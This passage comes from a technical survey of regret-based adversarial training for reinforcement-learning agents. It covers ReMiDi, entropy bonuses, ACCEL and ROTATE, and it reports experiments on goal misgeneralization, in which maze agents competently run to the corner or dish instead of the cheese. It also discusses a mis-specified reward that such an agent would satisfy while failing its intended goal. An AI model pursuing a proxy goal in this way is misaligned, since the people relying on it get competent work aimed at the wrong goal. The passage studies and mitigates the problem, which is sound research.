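Beukman and colleagues tested an approximate version, ReMiDi, on several tasks. In one, the agent chooses among 64 levers, gaining 1 for the correct lever and losing 1 for any other. The adversary can hide which lever is correct, which makes the gain and loss ten times as large. Guessing has a regret of about 19.7 when the answer is hidden, but regret is at most 2 when the answer is visible. Under standard regret-based training, the agent practised almost exclusively with hidden answers and learned to choose more or less at random even when it could see the correct lever. The ReMiDi agent did equally well with hidden answers and always pulled the correct lever when it could see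 it.

Beukman and colleagues designed these tasks to produce stagnation. They note that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, either because one policy can do well in every scenario or because errors in the regret estimates keep the adversary from settling on scenarios where regret cannot be reduced. They expect the problem to grow as the estimates improve. ReMiDi also requires knowing which histories a set of scenarios can produce, which may be impractical outside small simulations.

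### Keeping some weight on every scenario

A simpler remedy is to stop nature from abandoning any scenario. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, add a bonus to nature's objective for spreading its probability:

Σ_σ β(σ) R(π,σ) + α H(β)

where H(β) = −Σ_σ β(σ) log β(σ) is the entropy of the prior and α sets the size of the bonus. They also require a small minimum probability for every scenario. Villin and colleagues' occasional random draws in the cooking game have a similar effect.

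Leaving the minimum aside, nature's best response to a fixed policy is to weight each scenario in proportion to exp(R(π,σ)/α). With α = 0.1, an ordinary maze with a regret of 0.9 gets 37% as much weight as a T-maze with a regret of 1.0. Once the agent has reduced its regret in the ordinary maze to 0.5, that relative weight drops to 0.7%. The agent therefore gets little practice in the ordinary maze long before it has mastered it. A larger α slows this decline but moves training further from the worst case. Beukman and colleagues similarly object that, although stronger entropy bonuses could help, much of the training would still be wasted on scenarios where the agent has nothing left to learn.

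The bonus also makes the game easier to solve. Monette and colleagues point out that the guarantees for earlier regret-based methods hold only at equilibrium, which those methods may never reach. They prove that their algorithm reaches an approximately stationary point if nature's prior adapts much faster than the agent's policy. In their experiments, they dropped some of the proof's assumptions because performance was worse with them. The resulting method outperformed earlier ones in two of three environments.

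Some methods replace regret with "learnability", p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate in a scenario. This score is zero for scenarios the agent always or never solves. Training can still stagnate in the T-mazes, because an agent that guesses at random succeeds half the time, which gives the highest possible score.

### Wrong goals that fit the training data

Adversarial training can also neglect a scenario because that scenario rarely or never comes up. Abdel Sadek and colleagues examined the consequences for goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a wrong goal that fit its training. In their maze example, a mouse may learn to run to the corner where the cheese usually is, even when the cheese is elsewhere.

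A scenario is telling if it can reveal the difference between the right goal and the wrong one, meaning that some policy optimal for the wrong goal falls more than C short of the best achievable reward for the right goal. In every other scenario considered here, all policies optimal for the wrong goal are also optimal for the right one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the two types "distinguishing" and "non-distinguishing".

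The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average reward. Suppose total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and telling scenarios make up at most a share ε of training. Then some policy pursues the wrong goal in every scenario but still comes within ε of the best average reward in training, because it loses at most 1 in each telling scenario and nothing in the rest. If telling scenarios make up a share b of deployment, this policy falls more than bC short of the best average reward in deployment.

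For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes, running to the corner loses at most 0.01 of the reward on average. If the cheese is never in the corner in deployment, the same behaviour can lose nearly all of the reward. The theorem establishes only that such a policy exists, and whether training produces it depends on the learning algorithm.

The second theorem is the earlier guarantee for minimax regret. If a policy is within ε of the lowest worst-case regret, it is within ε of the best average reward under every distribution on the set. An agent that can see which scenario it is in could have zero regret everywhere, so a policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in each scenario, however rare. Conversely, a policy within ε of the best average reward under every distribution is within ε of the lowest worst-case regret.

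The theorem allows for an imperfect adversary. If the policy is within ε of the best reply to the adversary's distribution, and that distribution is within δ of the highest regret the adversary could cause, the loss is at most ε + δ. But the developer usually does not know δ, because the adversary may not have found the worst scenario.

The guarantee also weakens if the agent cannot tell which scenario it is in. The permitted loss then grows by the lowest achievable worst-case regret on the whole set minus the lowest achievable regret in deployment. If the set includes the T-mazes but deployment brings only ordinary mazes that one policy can solve, this difference is 1.0. An ordinary maze gives a reward of at most 0.9, so every policy meets the guarantee. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement like Beukman and colleagues' as a solution.

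Maximin utility gives no comparable protection if the set contains scenarios in which no policy can do well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents against an adversary that minimised reward. In most runs, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the mazes the adversary collected, compared with about 18% of randomly drawn mazes with the cheese in the corner. The agents did badly even in ordinary mazes.

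### How rare is too rare

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran their main experiments in three maze tasks on a 13 × 13 grid. In Cheese in the Corner, the wrong goal is to reach the corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the wrong goal is to reach the dish. In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens and uses up one key each time. Most training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, so an agent that gathers every key does well. The mazes that distinguish this wrong goal from the intended one have 10 keys and 3 chests, so gathering every key wastes time.

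The share of telling mazes in the training distribution was 0, between 0.001% and 10%, or 100%. The tests used only telling mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared three training methods:

- Domain randomisation trains the agent on mazes drawn directly from the training distribution.
- Prioritised level replay draws mazes from the same distribution, estimates the agent's regret in each, and trains the agent on a stored collection of those with the highest regret.
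- ACCEL does the same but also makes random edits to stored mazes and keeps the new versions with high regret. In the main experiments, an edit could move a wall or the mouse's starting point but could not turn an ordinary maze into a telling one.

To teach the right goal, domain randomisation needed about 10% of training mazes to distinguish it from a wrong one in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. Every regret-based method succeeded at 1% in Cheese in the Corner, and some succeeded at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%. Replay with estimated regret was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall.

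When 0.001% of the mazes in the training distribution are telling, an ACCEL run in either cheese task draws roughly 1.6 million mazes from it, of which about 16 are telling. Domain randomisation draws about as many mazes but uses each batch only once, whereas ACCEL can store the telling mazes it finds, vary them and train on them repeatedly.

The thresholds depend on the set-up. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input repeats the dish's position in six channels but gives the cheese's position in only one, which favours the wrong goal. With one channel for each, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small shares. Longer training also helped a little. At a share of 0.1%, domain randomisation gradually recovered when trained beyond 200 million steps, but at lower shares it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

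The agents that failed were still competent. They did well in ordinary mazes, and in telling mazes they reached the corner or the dish.

### When regret estimates mislead

Abdel Sadek and colleagues could compute exact regret with search algorithms written for each task, but developers usually have to estimate it. When the researchers instead estimated regret as the highest score the agent had ever achieved in a maze minus its current average, ACCEL did worse in Keys and Chests than domain randomisation. The mazes that expose the agent's mistakes have few chests, so the agent seldom achieved a high score in them by luck. Their estimated regret was therefore too low, and the adversary chose other mazes. ACCEL made matters worse by multiplying those other mazes.

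*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* finds the same weakness in mazes with a key and a locked door. The agent can ignore both in most randomly generated layouts, but in a few the door blocks the only route to the goal, and these are likely to be the hardest to learn. A common regret estimate gives high scores to mazes where the agent does better than it expected, which is the opposite of what makes a maze hard. Replay also depends on random generation to produce the important layouts, and it fails in larger environments.

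The paper's alternative estimate uses the agent's own predictions of its future reward. Suppose an agent in a maze predicts a reward of 0.3 at the start, reaches a point where it predicts 0.8, and then takes a wrong turn and earns nothing. If the environment is deterministic and the predictions are accurate, the agent could have earned 0.8 by repeating its first moves and then continuing as usual. Its regret is therefore at least 0.5, even though it has never succeeded in that maze. The paper combines a version of this estimate with a generator that builds the maze piece by piece as the agent explores, so the generator can learn which pieces caused the regret.

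Inaccurate predictions can give unsolvable mazes a high score, so the method sets the score to zero for any maze that the agent has never solved. This rule may also discard solvable mazes that are still too hard for the agent. The same trade-off affects regret estimates in general, because one cannot tell from an agent's failures alone whether success was possible.

### When the share is zero

No method in the main experiments recovered when the training distribution contained no telling mazes. Replay can only repeat mazes it has already drawn, and ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary maze into a telling one. Even calculating regret exactly made no difference, because the adversary had no telling maze to score.

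Abdel Sadek and colleagues then gave ACCEL less restricted edits. In the cheese tasks, the last edit to each maze moved the cheese to a random position. In Keys and Chests, it randomly made either keys or chests scarce. The adversary then filled its collection with mazes that could reveal a misgeneralized goal, even when the original distribution had none, and ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization.

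Despite this success, the guarantee still covers only the training set. The edits expanded that set to include the relevant variation because the designers knew what could vary and let the adversary vary it. If they had never considered that the cheese might move, they would have had no reason to let the adversary move it.

In another experiment, training covered only some of the relevant scenarios. The training mazes that could show whether an agent had learned the right goal had the cheese only within a square around the top-left corner, while test mazes could have it anywhere. Agents trained with regret-based methods learned the right goal in some of these cases, while those trained with domain randomisation did poorly at every square size. This is evidence that a policy can transfer beyond the support of its training distribution, but no theorem predicts when it will. Even when the cheese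 could be anywhere during training, some otherwise successful agents failed to find it in certain parts of the maze.

### Generating new partners

Training a new partner is the ad hoc teamwork counterpart of editing a maze. ROTATE, by Wang and colleagues, alternates between improving the agent and generating partners that expose its weaknesses. While the agent's policy stays fixed, ROTATE trains a new partner together with a companion that learns the best response to that partner. The partner learns to do well with the companion and badly with the agent, which makes the agent's regret high. ROTATE then adds the partner to a population and trains the agent with partners drawn uniformly from it. Wang and colleagues chose uniform sampling because otherwise two partners with conflicting conventions could take up all the training, as the T-mazes do.

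Training an agent with partners that only maximise its regret can teach it little about working with competent ones. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the agent chooses between A and B and its partner between X and Y. If the partner picks X, both earn 5 whatever the agent does. If the partner picks Y, both earn 1 when the agent picks A and 0 when it picks B. Regret is always zero with X, so a partner that maximises regret picks Y, even though every agent earns less with Y.

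ROTATE therefore also rewards the partner for what it achieves with its companion, multiplied by a weight λ. If the agent in the example always picks B, the partner's objective is 5λ for X and 1 + λ for Y, so X becomes the better choice once λ exceeds 1/4. In general, a partner that maximises this objective earns at least

λ/(1 + λ) × R_max + 1/(1 + λ) × R_min

with its best companion. R_max is the most that any partner can earn with its best companion, and R_min is the least that any partner can earn with the current agent. At λ = 1/4 the bound in the example is 1, exactly what Y earns with its best companion.

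A partner can satisfy this condition and still sabotage the agent. It might cooperate perfectly with its companion but stop cooperating as soon as the agent makes a move the companion would never make. ROTATE counters this by measuring regret and competence from all the states visited in training, including those that arise only when the partner plays with the agent. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches in a five-round matching game with an extra action that lowers both players' payoffs by 1 and ends the game. Partners trained on regret measured only from the start of the game chose this action with near certainty in over a third of the possible states, while ROTATE's partners almost never chose it.

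Wang and colleagues then tested ROTATE in five *Overcooked* kitchens and in a game where two players gather apples together. For each task they assembled 9 to 13 competent partners that the agent had not trained with, some trained by other methods and some programmed by hand. ROTATE had the highest average score in five of the six tasks. The worst-case scores below are shares of the estimated best possible reward with the least favourable partner.

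| Task | ROTATE | Best of six other methods | Training against partners that minimise reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering apples | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| Cramped Room | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Forced Coordination | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

ROTATE's lead in the worst case is mostly small. Cramped Room is the only task where its 95% confidence interval doesn't overlap the best competitor's. Its advantage is consistency, since the runner-up changes from task to task. Training against partners that minimise reward works best in Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook has a separate work area and can do the job almost alone, but it does very badly when the agent needs its partner's help.

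Wang and colleagues also tested the agents with programs that imitate recorded human players. In every kitchen, ROTATE averaged at least 0.61 of the score that two copies of the imitating program achieve together, whereas each of the other methods fell to 0.50 or below in at least one kitchen.

Much of the benefit seems to come from the population itself. An agent trained from scratch on ROTATE's final population did about as well as ROTATE's own agent in three of the six tasks and worse in the other three.

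### The limits of a generator

A generator can cover many more scenarios than a designer could list one by one. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), which extends regret-based training to combinations of environments and co-players, describes minimax regret as reducing the largest gap in performance across all possible environments. A 13 × 13 grid has more than 10^50 possible arrangements of walls, and at equilibrium the minimax-regret guarantee covers all those the generator can produce, but not those it can't.

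A guarantee over "all possible environments" covers only those the generator can produce. In the original framework of Dennis and colleagues, the developer provides an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of obstacles, and the adversary chooses their values. An adversary that can only place walls will never produce a locked door or a slippery floor. The developer therefore lists the ways scenarios can vary instead of the scenarios themselves, and the guarantee covers only the kinds of variation on that list. Such a list is usually easier to write, since a developer is more likely to think of "the cheese can be anywhere" than to write down every position. But the developer can still overlook a variable altogether.

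The larger range also makes the guarantee harder to verify. A developer can measure the agent's utility with each of ten partners and take the lowest figure as a floor. It is impossible to test all 10^50 mazes this way, so the developer has to trust that the adversary found the worst ones.

ROTATE's training also excludes or discourages some kinds of partner, sometimes deliberately. In fully observable tasks, its partners choose their actions from the current state alone, so the generator cannot produce one that remembers how the agent behaved earlier and adjusts to it, as people do. The competence terms also discourage some partners that a real agent might meet. Wang and colleagues describe a robot chef in a narrow kitchen that shuts down for the rest of the episode if anyone comes too close. A manufacturer could have good safety reasons for building such a robot, but no partner can finish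 a dish once it has stopped, so ROTATE penalises a generator that produces it. Wang and colleagues justify the restriction by assuming that partners in deployment will be competent, and they chose their test partners to match. Their results therefore don't show how the agent would perform if that assumption were wrong.

A generator also needs a correct reward in every scenario it creates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume the reward is reliable in telling scenarios but acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. Suppose a programmer who has only seen cheese in the corner writes a reward for reaching the corner. If an adversary then moves the cheese, the agent will still have zero measured regret as long as it runs to the corner. Training on more varied mazes would only make the agent better at reaching the corner, even when the cheese is elsewhere.
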